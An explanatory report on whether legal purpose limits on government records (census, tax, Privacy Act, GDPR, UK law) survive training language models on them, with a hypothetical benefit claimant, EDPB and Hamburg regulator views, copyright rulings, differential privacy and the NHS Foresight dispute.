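# Enforcing purpose limitation when language models are trained on government records

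## Legal limits on the use of government records, and what training does with a record

Purpose limitation is the rule that an organisation which collects data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. Governments have particular reason to accept this rule because they can compel people to answer. A household must complete the census form, a worker must file a tax return, and a person must tell an agency about their income, health and living arrangements to get a benefit. Many statutes limit what officials may do with the answers. Government records about people or firms are restricted records if a statute limits their use. They include census forms, tax returns, many benefit files and firms' replies to official surveys.

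A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and can then draft letters, summarise files and answer questions. If an agency trains one on records it holds, the records stay in their files under the same rules, but people can copy the model, share it and use it for other tasks. Legislators wrote most of the relevant rules for records, copies and publications, before such models existed.

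### Two kinds of rule

A confidentiality rule forbids revealing an identifiable person's or firm's data. Purpose limitation restricts what the holder may do with the data, even if nobody else sees it. A census clerk who posts a neighbour's form online breaks a confidentiality rule. If the clerk instead searches the forms for households that owe tax and tells nobody, the clerk has revealed nothing but has violated purpose limitation by using the forms for something other than statistics.

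United States census law restricts both the use and the disclosure of census information. Section 9(a)(1) of the U.S. Code's *Title 13—Census* bars the Secretary of Commerce, whose department contains the Census Bureau, and the department's staff from using the information "for any purpose other than the statistical purposes for which it is supplied". Section 9(a)(2) bars any publication that would make a particular person's or establishment's data identifiable, and section 9(a)(3) bars letting anyone except sworn staff examine the individual reports. The word "or" joins the three prohibitions, so an official can breach one while respecting the others. In 1962 Congress added protection for the copies that firms and individuals keep of their own answers. Other government bodies may not demand those copies, and courts may not admit them as evidence without the owner's consent.

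Section 8 allows the Secretary to give outsiders tables and other statistical materials from the Bureau if the materials do not disclose what any particular respondent reported. Section 8(c) also limits how the information may be used after a lawful release. Nobody may use it to harm the respondent or anyone else it concerns, except to prosecute a suspected violation of the census law itself.

The criminal penalty covers fewer acts than the prohibitions do. Under section 214, reproduced on the U.S. Census Bureau's *Title 13* page, sworn staff who publish or communicate protected information face a fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The clerk who searched for tax debtors and told nobody has broken section 9 but, as the text reads, has not committed the section 214 offence.

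### Other United States statutes

Other federal statistical agencies work under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and replaced with a revised version in 2019. Its definitions, in the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* (2023), are the fullest in American law. A statistical purpose is "the description, estimation, or analysis of the characteristics of groups" without identifying the people or organisations in them. It includes developing methods and information resources that support such work, and the definition of "statistical activities" lists models among those resources. An equation that fills in missing survey answers would be an ordinary example. The definitions do not settle whether training a language model also fits.

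A nonstatistical purpose is any use of data "in identifiable form" for something other than a statistical purpose. The definition includes administrative, regulatory, law enforcement and adjudicatory purposes that affect the rights, privileges or benefits of a particular identifiable respondent. Data are in identifiable form if someone could reasonably infer the respondent's identity from them, directly or indirectly.

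CIPSEA, like census law, limits both use and disclosure. When an agency has collected data under a pledge of confidentiality and for exclusively statistical purposes, its staff and agents must use the data only for those purposes. The agency may not disclose the data in identifiable form for any other use without the respondent's informed consent. "Agents" can include outside researchers and contractors, even those who only design or maintain the storage systems, so a company that an agency hires to train a model could come under the same limits. Wilful disclosure carries a heavier penalty than in census law, at up to five years in prison, a $250,000 fine, or both. As in census law, though, the U.S. Code provides no matching offence for wilful misuse that stays inside the agency.

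Most other federal files about people come under the Privacy Act of 1974 (5 U.S.C. § 552a), which protects citizens and lawful permanent residents but not firms. The Act defines a "record" as any information about an individual that an agency maintains and that contains a name, number or other identifier. A "system of records" is a group of records from which the agency retrieves information by that identifier. So a box of letters that staff search only by date is not a system of records, even if every letter has a name on it. Courts have also required a disclosure to trace back to a retrieval from such a system for the Act to cover it, according to rulings collected by the U.S. Department of Justice. The World Privacy Forum says in *From the Filing Cabinet to the Cloud* that the system-of-records concept reflects an age of file cabinets and mainframe computers.

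An agency may not disclose a record from a system of records without the person's written request or consent, unless one of thirteen conditions applies. Some are specific, such as a court order, a written request from a law enforcement agency, or a transfer to the Census Bureau for its surveys. The most flexible is "routine use", which means disclosing a record for a purpose "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected". This is the Act's main purpose rule, and it applies to disclosures. Within the agency, employees may instead have a record if they need it to perform their duties. An agency that trains a model on its own files must therefore consider whether its employees need the records for their duties, while handing the files to another agency as a routine use requires a compatible purpose.

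Agencies set their own routine uses by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and allowing at least 30 days for comment. The Association of Public Data Users (APDU, 2026) points out that agencies do not have to contact the people whose data they already hold. The World Privacy Forum argues that the compatibility standard never effectively limited disclosures. If so, the American purpose rule with the widest reach was weak well before anyone trained a model on the records.

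The Privacy Act is stricter about "matching programs", in which agencies compare computerised files to check, for example, whether people qualify for benefits. The agencies need a written agreement that states the purpose, describes the records and provides for their destruction. It lapses after at most 18 months unless they renew it. Before cutting anyone's payments, they must normally verify the result independently and give the person a chance to contest it. Matches for research or statistics are exempt from these requirements if nobody may use the specific data to make decisions about specific individuals. Anyone harmed by a breach of the Act can sue the agency, and can recover damages if the breach was intentional or wilful. These suits can cover misuse of records as well as disclosure.

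Section 6103 of the U.S. Code's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code* makes tax returns and "return information" confidential, and forbids officials and other authorised recipients to disclose them unless the tax code allows it. Return information covers almost any data that the tax authority receives or prepares about a person's liability, including the fact that an examination is under way. It excludes only data that nobody could associate with a particular taxpayer. Disclosure means making the information known "to any person in any manner whatever".

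Tax law sets its purpose limits in the exceptions to its secrecy rule. Under the U.S. Code, Treasury staff may see returns when their tax administration duties require it, and state tax officials may see them only as needed to administer state tax laws. Prosecutors who want a return for an ordinary criminal case need an order from a federal judge, who must find reasonable cause to believe that a specific crime took place and that the information is not reasonably available elsewhere. "Tax administration" is a broad term, though, and includes enforcement, litigation and gathering statistics.

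### European Union and United Kingdom law

The term "purpose limitation" comes from European law. Article 5(1)(b) of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars further processing incompatible with those purposes. The GDPR also treats confidentiality as a separate principle, in Article 5(1)(f).

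Article 5(1)(b) also makes a large allowance for scientific or historical research, statistics, and archiving in the public interest. Further processing for these purposes does not count as incompatible if it meets the safeguards that Article 89(1) requires. Recital 162, part of the Regulation's explanatory preamble, narrows the allowance for statistics. According to the text in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, a statistical purpose implies that the result is aggregate data and that nobody uses the result or the underlying personal data to support decisions about a particular person.

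The United Kingdom has moved that definition from the preamble into binding law, through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The relevant provisions have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. They also list what a controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data, must weigh before using data for a new purpose:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which the controller collected the data
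- the nature of the processing, including whether the data are of a specially sensitive kind
- the possible consequences for the people concerned
- safeguards such as encryption

Some purposes count as compatible without any weighing, including research and statistics, if the safeguards are in place, and certain public objectives, where legislation authorises the processing. Stricter terms apply to data that the controller first collected by consent. Scientific research now expressly includes "technological development or demonstration", commercial or not, if it can reasonably be described as scientific, and a developer training a model might well rely on those words. Even if the purpose is compatible, Article 5(3) of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires a separate legal ground for the processing to be lawful.

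The EU text may also change. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026) quotes the European Commission's proposal that research and statistics count as compatible "independent of the conditions of Article 6(4)", which contains the EU's ordinary compatibility test. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). An earlier draft from the Council's presidency had restored the reference to Article 6(4) but still treated research as compatible without a further test. The agreed position would also let organisations process personal data to develop and run AI on the ground of "legitimate interest", without consent, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). That provision concerns the legal ground for processing, not its purpose, and under the present GDPR public authorities cannot rely on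 that ground when performing their tasks. None of these changes is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027.

### How training works

Training starts by splitting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure. Given a sequence of tokens, the procedure uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that might come next.

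Software then compares those probabilities with real text, usually measuring the error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.02, the error is about 3.9. At 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 1 it is zero. For each weight, the software calculates how a small change would alter the error, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. A weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the average error over a batch of text, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which that error changes with the weight, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The software repeats this for each batch. Large models have billions of weights and train on trillions of tokens.

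Training on a record therefore makes many small adjustments across the model's weights, mixed with the adjustments from all the other text, so no row or field holds the record. Once training ends, the model needs only its weights and code to run, and an agency could delete the original file without changing the model's answers. The model may still contain parts of the record, because models can memorise particular passages, and how much they retain has to be tested by experiment.

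Developers use this procedure at two stages. Pretraining starts with random weights and uses a huge, general collection of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, specialised set, such as an agency's case notes, often with several passes over the same text.

An agency can also connect a model to its records without training on them. When a user asks a question, software finds the relevant record in a database and adds it to the text the model processes before answering. The weights do not change. The agency can check who is asking, log each look-up and delete a record the next day, much as it could with any other computer system. If the model had been fine-tuned on the record, deleting it from the database would not change the weights.

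### One record from collection to later use

Suppose Dana Ortiz applies to a federal agency for a disability benefit. Ortiz reports earnings of $1,840 a month, a back injury and a lodger who pays $300. The form states the purpose of collecting this information, to decide and pay claims, and lists the routine uses, as the Privacy Act requires. The agency files the answers under Ortiz's Social Security number, so they are a record in a system of records.

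Two years later the agency fine-tunes a model on two million case files, including this one, to help staff draft decision letters. Training is the earliest point at which the agency could break a legal limit on using the file. If the law did not permit this use, the agency has broken the limit once the training software has processed the file, even if it deletes the model the same evening. The legal test would depend on where the data came from. Agency staff using their own files would have to show that they needed them for their duties. If the same facts had come from a tax return, Treasury staff would need a tax administration purpose, and if they had come from a census form, the purpose would have to be statistical.

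The finished model goes to several offices. A clerk with no right to see the file types Ortiz's name and the opening words of a case note, and the model completes the note with Ortiz's real earnings and injury. This is **a leak from the model**, and the confidentiality rule applies to it. It could happen even if the training was lawful.

In **the model's later use**, the agency lends the model to another department, which uses it to rank people for fraud investigations. The model gives high scores to people who have both a back injury and income from a lodger, because that combination often went with disputed claims in the case files. It never reproduces a line from any file. Investigators visit Ortiz, and also a neighbour who has never claimed a benefit. Information that people gave to receive a payment now helps officials choose whom to investigate, though nobody has seen a record they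 were not entitled to see. Any breach at this point would be of purpose limitation alone, and would depend on whether running the model counts as using Ortiz's record.

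## Four answers to whether the limits survive training

Whether the fraud investigators are using Ortiz's record depends partly on what a trained model is. Some regulators and lawyers see the weights as statistics about language that contain nobody's data. On this view, the limits on a record end with training and apply again only when an output reveals something about a person. Others think weights can contain records, and that when they do, the limits still apply to the model, whoever has it. Several computer scientists would train the model with a mathematical guarantee that no single person's record has much effect on it. A philosopher and a legal scholar in Germany would limit the model to the purpose for which the data was originally collected, even if the model contains no information about any individual.

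### Weights as statistics about language

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), makes the clearest case that a model holds no personal data. The GDPR defines personal data as any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, and it does not cover anonymous information. The authority argues that nothing in a language model's weights relates to anyone in this sense.

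In the paper's example, the name "Mia Müller" enters the model as four fragments, called tokens ("M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller"). In training, the model registers that "ller" often follows "Mü" in German texts about many different people. HmbBfDI compares these fragments with data that the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has treated as personal, such as internet addresses, examination answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those points to a particular person or to something connected with one. A fragment like "ller" does not and, according to the authority, neither do the relationships between fragments. Denmark's regulator had earlier compared a model to a statistical report, which draws on people's data but contains only aggregated conclusions.

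Attackers have made some models reproduce passages from their training text, but HmbBfDI doubts that this shows the models store personal data in the legal sense. It relies on the legal test for identifying a person, which counts only lawful methods that do not take disproportionate time, money or labour. Attacking a model takes expertise, and the attacker needs the original training data to tell a real record from an invented one. The attack might also be a crime under German law. The authority still tells organisations to install filters against such attacks.

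If HmbBfDI is right, an agency can store a language model without processing personal data, so the principles in Article 5 of the GDPR, including purpose limitation, do not apply to the model itself. They do apply to training, and an organisation that trains on personal data needs a legal basis. But training without one does not make it unlawful to use the finished model. People keep their rights over personal data in a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

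*LLMs Are Not Databases*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research centre, reaches a similar conclusion about United States law. It surveys federal statutes on health, credit, children's, financial and video-viewing data. Liability under them generally arises when a particular kind of organisation misuses identifiable information, discloses it or fails to protect it. None of the statutes treats a model's weights as a record, and ICLE expects a court challenge if a regulator tries to read them that way. ICLE also argues that rules based on comparing models to databases would hold back useful models to prevent a harm it considers rare. The brief does not consider whether the training was lawful.

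ICLE's argument is stronger on disclosure limits than on purpose limits. One of its examples, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, allows companies to supply credit reports only for listed purposes, such as decisions on loans, insurance or jobs. ICLE accepts that the Act could cover a company whose model supplies information for those decisions, whatever the weights contain. So a purpose rule can apply to how people use a model without anyone having to find a record inside it.

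The argument also depends on who trained the model. Most of the statutes in the survey do not bind a company that trains on general web text, because it is not a hospital, a bank or a credit bureau. But an agency that trains on its own files is already regulated by the Privacy Act, CIPSEA or census law. ICLE does not discuss those laws.

### Weights that can hold records

The argument from tokens has trouble with ordinary text files, which also store a name as a string of numbers, none of which identifies anyone on its own. Nobody doubts that a file full of names is personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, similarly says in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. Other German regulators also disagree with Hamburg's. Baden-Württemberg's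 authority considers that numbers used to code data may identify a person, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), says that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018), in *Algorithms that remember*, made the legal case for treating some models as personal data. In a model inversion attack, an organisation combines a trained model with a separate file about some of the people in the training data to infer further facts about them. Its inferences are more accurate for these people than for people outside the training data. They cite researchers who used some demographic information and a model for choosing anticoagulant doses to recover patients' genetic markers. Membership inference reveals only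 that a person was in the training data, but that can be sensitive if the data cover, say, people with dementia.

Veale and colleagues then compare such a model to pseudonymised data, whose identifying details have been removed and kept separately. The GDPR still counts pseudonymised data as personal. In the comparison, the model is the pseudonymised training set and the separate file is the key. Different organisations may hold the model and the file, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2016, in a case about internet addresses, that one organisation does not have to hold all the information needed to identify someone. The argument covers only models vulnerable to these attacks, and it does not depend on the much broader idea that a model contains people's data simply because it affects them.

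An organisation that received a vulnerable model might then have to publish where the data in it came from, and discard the model once it no longer had grounds to keep the data. Passing the model on without a legal basis could amount to a data breach. Veale and colleagues admit that one person's objection might block everyone's use of a model, because querying it is more like consulting every record at once than looking up one. They call this "highly problematic". They also knew of no such attack outside research.

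EDPB turned the idea into a test in December 2024, after Ireland's regulator asked for an opinion. Some models fail it by design, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice or one built to answer questions about named people from its training data. Regulators must judge other models case by case. A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data went into it:

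- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain the data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident

The regulator must consider every method that the organisation or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from the model. It may accept less testing for a model that only employees can reach than for a public one, but must allow for the chance that outsiders gain access. The developer can offer evidence such as filtered training data, differential privacy or the results of simulated attacks. The EDPB treats none of these as conclusive, and warns that passing tests against known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks. A developer that cannot document its claim of anonymity may be in breach of the GDPR for that reason alone.

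If the model holds personal data, the GDPR continues to apply when people use it, and a regulator that finds the training unlawful can even order the developer to erase the model. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the training was unlawful, though the regulator can still act against the training itself. The EDPB and HmbBfDI therefore agree that the GDPR does not limit the purposes for which people can use a model that holds no personal data. They disagree on whether a language model can be assumed to hold none or must be shown to hold none.

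Suppose that Ortiz had applied to a European agency. If a clerk could extract Ortiz's earnings from the model, lending it to the fraud department would mean passing on Ortiz's data, and the new purpose would have to be compatible with the old one. If nobody could extract anything, the training records would not limit the purposes for which the department could use the model, though it would still need a legal ground to process the current details of the people it ranked. The EDPB expects developers to describe a model's purpose in some detail, including its intended functions and what they know about where it will be deployed. But its Opinion expressly leaves out the compatibility test, so the most direct question about purpose limitation remains open.

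California put a similar idea into law with AB 1008, which amended the state's consumer privacy act to specify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. The law was enacted on 28 September 2024 (CalMatters, *AB 1008*, 2024) and took effect on 1 January 2025 (EPIC, *California Legislative Session Roundup*).

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), an analysis of the bill for legislators, sets out the arguments on each side. The bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, compared language models to zip files. She thought a business that compressed personal information into a model and sent it to a buyer should face the same rules as one that sent a compressed spreadsheet. Industry groups replied that model weights contain no personal data and that a business could not find one person's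 information in them to hand over or delete.

The bill originally listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks", but Bauer-Kahan agreed to replace those words with the phrase about AI systems. The change made the law harder to interpret, because a system and the model inside it can be treated differently. HmbBfDI, for instance, accepts that a complete system such as a chatbot can output personal data, but denies that the model stores any. Before enactment, the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) warned in its *Letter on AB 1008* (2024) that the bill contained several ambiguities that regulators would probably have to resolve. ICLE interprets California law as not covering weights, but does not address the amendment. The privacy act binds businesses and excludes information lawfully made public through government records, so AB 1008 is relevant to restricted records mainly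 as an example of how a legislature might draft such a rule.

In *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a paper on copyright, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann say that a model has memorised a work if someone could reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that work. By this definition, memorisation happens during training, and the model contains the copy whether or not anyone prompts it to produce the passage. This is true even though no individual weight means anything. If the same reasoning applies to restricted records, an agency that hands over a model that has memorised a case file has handed over part of the file, even if the recipient never asks for it.

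### Two copyright rulings

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich each had to decide whether a model contained copies of protected works. They reached opposite results.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models reflect what they learn from the training data as a whole and do not store particular texts. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court ruled that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the words existed in the weights only as numerical values. The court also refused to apply the German exception for text and data mining, which permits copying for automated analysis, because keeping whole lyrics in a model goes beyond analysis.

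A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled on a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself, for lack of evidence that it took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but held that this model was not one because its weights had never stored Getty's pictures.

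The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court had outputs that matched the lyrics, while the London judge worked from evidence that the weights stored no images. Both courts looked at what the particular model retained, which is closer to the EDPB's case-by-case test than to the HmbBfDI's general conclusion about language models. Both rulings are first-instance decisions. The Munich judgment was not final when issued, and in December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

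Neither ruling decides anything about personal data, and copyright is an imperfect comparison. A copyright claim usually requires a substantial part of a work, whereas one line from a benefit file can be enough to identify Ortiz and reveal the back injury. Copyright also mostly concerns copying, so a court could find no copy of a file in a model and still have to decide whether the agency used the file for a forbidden purpose.

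### A guarantee made during training

Testing a model for leaks has no natural end, because a new attack may succeed where known ones failed. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, avoids this problem by setting a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what is released. The limit holds whatever the attacker tries or already knows, and later processing of the result cannot weaken it. If an agency applies it during training, it covers the weights and everything the model later produces from them.

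Dwork and Aaron Roth explain the reasoning behind it with an example in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014). A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises a smoker's premium. The smoker is worse off, but the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker's data, so they do not count the harm as a breach of the smoker's privacy. The argument fits well with the legal idea of a statistical purpose. If the agency's model would have come out almost the same without Ortiz's file, it contains knowledge about claimants in general.

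John Abowd, the Census Bureau's chief scientist when it adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census, connected the method to the Bureau's legal duty of confidentiality. Every accurate table published from confidential answers reveals a little about the people who gave them, and with enough tables an outsider can work out the answers. An agency therefore has to limit the total information its tables reveal, because approving each table separately cannot protect people. A language model that will answer any number of questions raises the same problem, and nobody could review its answers in advance.

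*Bridging the Gap between Computer Science and Legal Approaches to Privacy* (2018), by Nissim and eight co-authors, proves that differentially private analyses meet a formal version of the privacy standard in the United States law on student records. The paper models the law's requirements as a game in which an attacker tries to learn protected facts about a student from published results. Where the law was vague, Nissim and his colleagues chose the reading that helped the attacker, so that the proof would also hold under readings less favourable to the attacker. In 2020, Aloni Cohen and Nissim studied the GDPR's notion of "singling out" a person. They found that differential privacy prevents a precisely defined form of singling out, while an older technique called k-anonymity may not. They regard preventing this form of singling out as necessary but not sufficient for anonymity under the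 GDPR.

These proofs limit what someone can learn about an individual from a result, but not what an agency does with that result. The guarantee also compares the model with one trained on all the files except one person's, whereas the link between back injuries, lodgers and disputed claims came from two million files together. Ortiz's file may have made no difference, but there would be no fraud-ranking model without the claimants' files as a whole. Whether that counts as using the records depends on how a court reads the statute.

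Veale and colleagues point out that, in practice, small software errors can undermine the protection, and that protecting people with extreme values, such as the very rich, may require so much noise that the results become absurd.

### A purpose limit on the model itself

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* that a model that protects everyone in its training data can still do serious harm. They imagine a university hospital that trains a model to detect psychiatric illness from recordings of patients' voices. The patients volunteer to improve treatment, and the hospital anonymises both the data and the model. It then sells the model to an insurer, which uses it on people who call its telephone line to estimate their risk. No patient's record has leaked, but the model can harm callers who never took part in the study.

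European law does little to stop the sale, because the GDPR's purpose rule covers personal data and the model no longer contains any. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier say that anonymisation, including by differential privacy, "breaks the purpose limitation". The GDPR does apply when the insurer analyses a caller's voice, but they argue that a caller who needs insurance has little choice about consenting. They also think the GDPR's allowance for research widens the gap, because nothing keeps the resulting model within research. They cite as a warning UK Biobank, a research database of volunteers' health information, which shared anonymised data with insurance providers.

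Their proposal has two rules. People could train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data were collected. Anyone who trained a model on a dataset, even an anonymised one, would first have to show what those purposes were. This second duty, which they call "backward accountability", would bind each later user in the chain.

Developers would also have to assess, before training, how other people might misuse the model. If they found a high-risk use, they would have to enter the model in a public register. A developer who wanted to publish the weights of a registered model would need an authority's permission. The authority could instead require hosted access, in which the model stays on the developer's computers and outsiders send it queries. The developer could then turn away users whose purposes do not match. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest adding these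 duties to the EU's AI Act. Writing before the Act's final text was public, they read it as regulating risky uses but not the sale or transfer of a model.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier themselves report the oldest objection, that purpose limits prevent the unexpected discoveries that make large datasets valuable. They answer that people are more willing to share data for research if they can trust that the results will stay within research. ICLE's worry about deterring useful models would also apply, even more strongly, because this proposal restricts models that leak nothing.

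Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticise the GDPR for letting organisations judge whether their own new purposes are compatible, but in their scheme developers assess the risk themselves, and that assessment determines whether a model goes on the register. They are also inconsistent about how strict the limit would be, since their definition confines a model to the original purposes but elsewhere they allow compatible ones. This could decide the matter for Ortiz, because an agency could plausibly argue that detecting fraud is compatible with deciding claims, though it is not the same purpose.

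Government records suit the proposal better than most data because a statute or published notice usually states why an agency collected them, whereas people write web pages for countless reasons. American law also has a partial precedent in section 8(c) of the census law, whose limit on use continues after a lawful release. A rule like that would not obviously help Ortiz's neighbour, who was never in the data.

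### Where the answers part

The deepest disagreement is about whether a limit covers use or only disclosure. If it covers only disclosure, an agency complies as long as its model reveals nothing, so it makes sense to monitor the model's outputs, as HmbBfDI and ICLE recommend. If it also covers use, as section 9 of the census law does, an agency might violate it even with a model that passes every test for leaks. European law applies purpose limitation only to personal data, which is why Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want new legislation.

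HmbBfDI's position becomes harder to defend the more of a record the weights retain and the easier it is to extract. Whether a model passes the EDPB's test depends on the same evidence, so one model could pass and another fail. Enforcement is also difficult because someone has to prove that a particular record was used in training. If nobody can prove this from the model, regulators and courts will have to rely on documents that the agency itself keeps.

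Abowd's argument depends on outsiders being able to rebuild records from results that look harmless one at a time. If they can, checking outputs individually will not protect people, and the case for a guarantee during training is strong. But the guarantee reduces accuracy, and an agency may be tempted to weaken it until the model is useful enough, when it may then offer little protection. The proposal to limit the model itself avoids this loss of accuracy, but an authority would have to find out what people are doing with a model after copies of it have left the agency.

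## Whether a purpose limit can be broken when no record leaks

In June 2025 NHS England, which runs England's public health service, paused work on an AI model called Foresight after doctors questioned whether the researchers had permission to train it on patient records. The doctors did not allege that any patient's data had leaked.

### Foresight and the Covid-19 records

Researchers at University College London and King's College London turned each patient's medical history into a sequence of codes for diagnoses, procedures and medicines. They trained Foresight to predict the next code, much as a language model predicts the next word. Ellershaw's presentation on the project, *Foresight* (2025), describes a model that is small by current standards, with 243 million weights and the same architecture as Meta's Llama language models. Training took four days on eight graphics processors.

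The records covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion medical events between November 2018 and December 2023, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. Names and other direct identifiers had been removed. The researchers worked inside NHS England's secure research environment, and both the records and the trained model stayed there.

Some of the records came from general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who hold most patients' long-term notes. In April 2020 the British Medical Association (BMA), which is the doctors' trade union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) backed an emergency plan to collect coded data from every practice in England. Government directions required practices to supply the data. In its notice to patients, NHS England (2026) lists the Covid-19 purposes of the collection, such as tracking the disease, managing services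 under strain, and "research and planning in relation to COVID-19". It also says it will consult the BMA and the RCGP on all requests for the data, and that two advisory groups will consider any request for individual patients' records.

On 29 May 2025, the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) emailed NHS England about Foresight. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that David Wrigley of the BMA said GPs had not known that anyone was using the Covid-19 data to train an AI model. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the RCGP, wanted to be sure that the data "isn't being used beyond its scope". The committee asked NHS England to stop the processing and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator. NHS England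 paused the project, and its data protection office began a review, according to the 5 June minutes in NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025).

Much of NHS England's public defence concerned confidentiality. According to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), it told the trade press that only approved researchers had worked on the project and that staff check every result before it leaves the secure environment. Neither point answers the doctors' objection. NHS England did address permission in a third point, saying that the work came under a data sharing agreement with a consortium of researchers and that a GP advisory group had reviewed the agreement.

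The campaign group medConfidential disputes that this was enough. The agreement dates from 2020 and covers research on Covid-19 and heart disease. The GP group discussed it in June 2020 and July 2021, before Foresight began in 2023. medConfidential's complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), reports no mention of the model in the advisory groups' minutes. In it, medConfidential says that Health Data Research UK, the charity that coordinated the consortium, approved new projects through its own board. medConfidential also points out that removing names did not take the records outside data protection law. For example, the dates on which a woman gave birth to three children are almost certainly unique to her.

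Whether Foresight was Covid-19 research is less clear than either side suggests. Ellershaw describes tests of how well the model predicted some 1,500 diseases in the 30 days after a Covid-19 infection and over the whole of 2023, and those results would bear on the direct and indirect effects of the pandemic. But the first aim in the presentation is to show that the NHS can train AI models on national data at scale, and NHS England's page lists moving beyond Covid-19 research among the next steps. The same training run served both aims, and a rule written for projects with a single purpose does not settle how to treat it.

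Ellershaw also says that the model and its predictions are "restricted to the same DSA" (data sharing agreement) as the records. So the parties had extended the purpose limit to the weights by contract, without needing to settle whether the weights contained anybody's data.

The ICO's conclusions are known mainly from secondhand accounts, because in September 2025 it released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025). medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, which is openly hostile to the project, says the ICO held NHS England responsible for the data and accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a Covid-19 project, but found that the researchers had not followed NHS England's rules. If that account is right, the ICO found a procedural failure and accepted the project's stated purpose largely without verifying it.

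Foresight was still on hold after the researchers published a preprint about it in August 2026. By then they had trained several versions and measured their accuracy, but they had not asked to take any results out of the secure environment before the pause, as medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) also notes. Even with so little leakage, there was a serious dispute about purpose.

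Meanwhile, the government has widened the permitted uses of the GP data. According to NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research Service*, new directions in 2026 let NHS England share the same data with approved health studies, but only for patients who have consented, or who lack capacity and have a family member or other consultee who supports their taking part. medConfidential calls this tearing up the original promise, though the government did change the rules publicly and before the new use. The new directions would not authorise training a model on nearly everyone's records.

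### Whether training is itself a permitted use

Training uses a record in the ordinary sense of the word. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) describes training as a secondary use of health data in most jurisdictions, usually done under broad consent or a waiver of consent, so patients rarely learn which models their data helped to train. There is little dispute under European law that purpose limitation applies to training, and even Hamburg's regulator accepts that it does.

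American law is less uniform. The Privacy Act mostly regulates disclosure, so an agency's position depends on who does the training. In *Using AI to Improve the Government*, Frazier (2025) considered reports that staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had put Department of Education records into an AI system. Frazier concluded that entering personal information into such a system is likely to be a disclosure, because it gives the company that runs the system access to the records, and courts have treated giving access as disclosure. Frazier thought the answer was less clear if the model ran on government computers, though the DOGE staff's own access was probably a disclosure too, since they did not work for the department.

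Frazier was writing about entering records into a finished system. The reasoning applies at least as well to training by an outside company, which would receive whole files and keep what it made from them. It applies poorly when an agency's employees train a model on the agency's own machines. The remaining question is then whether those employees need the records for their duties, and an agency that has told its staff to build a model can usually say that they do. The premise that a model raises no purpose question if it reveals nothing is therefore close to correct under the Privacy Act, at least while the model stays inside the agency.

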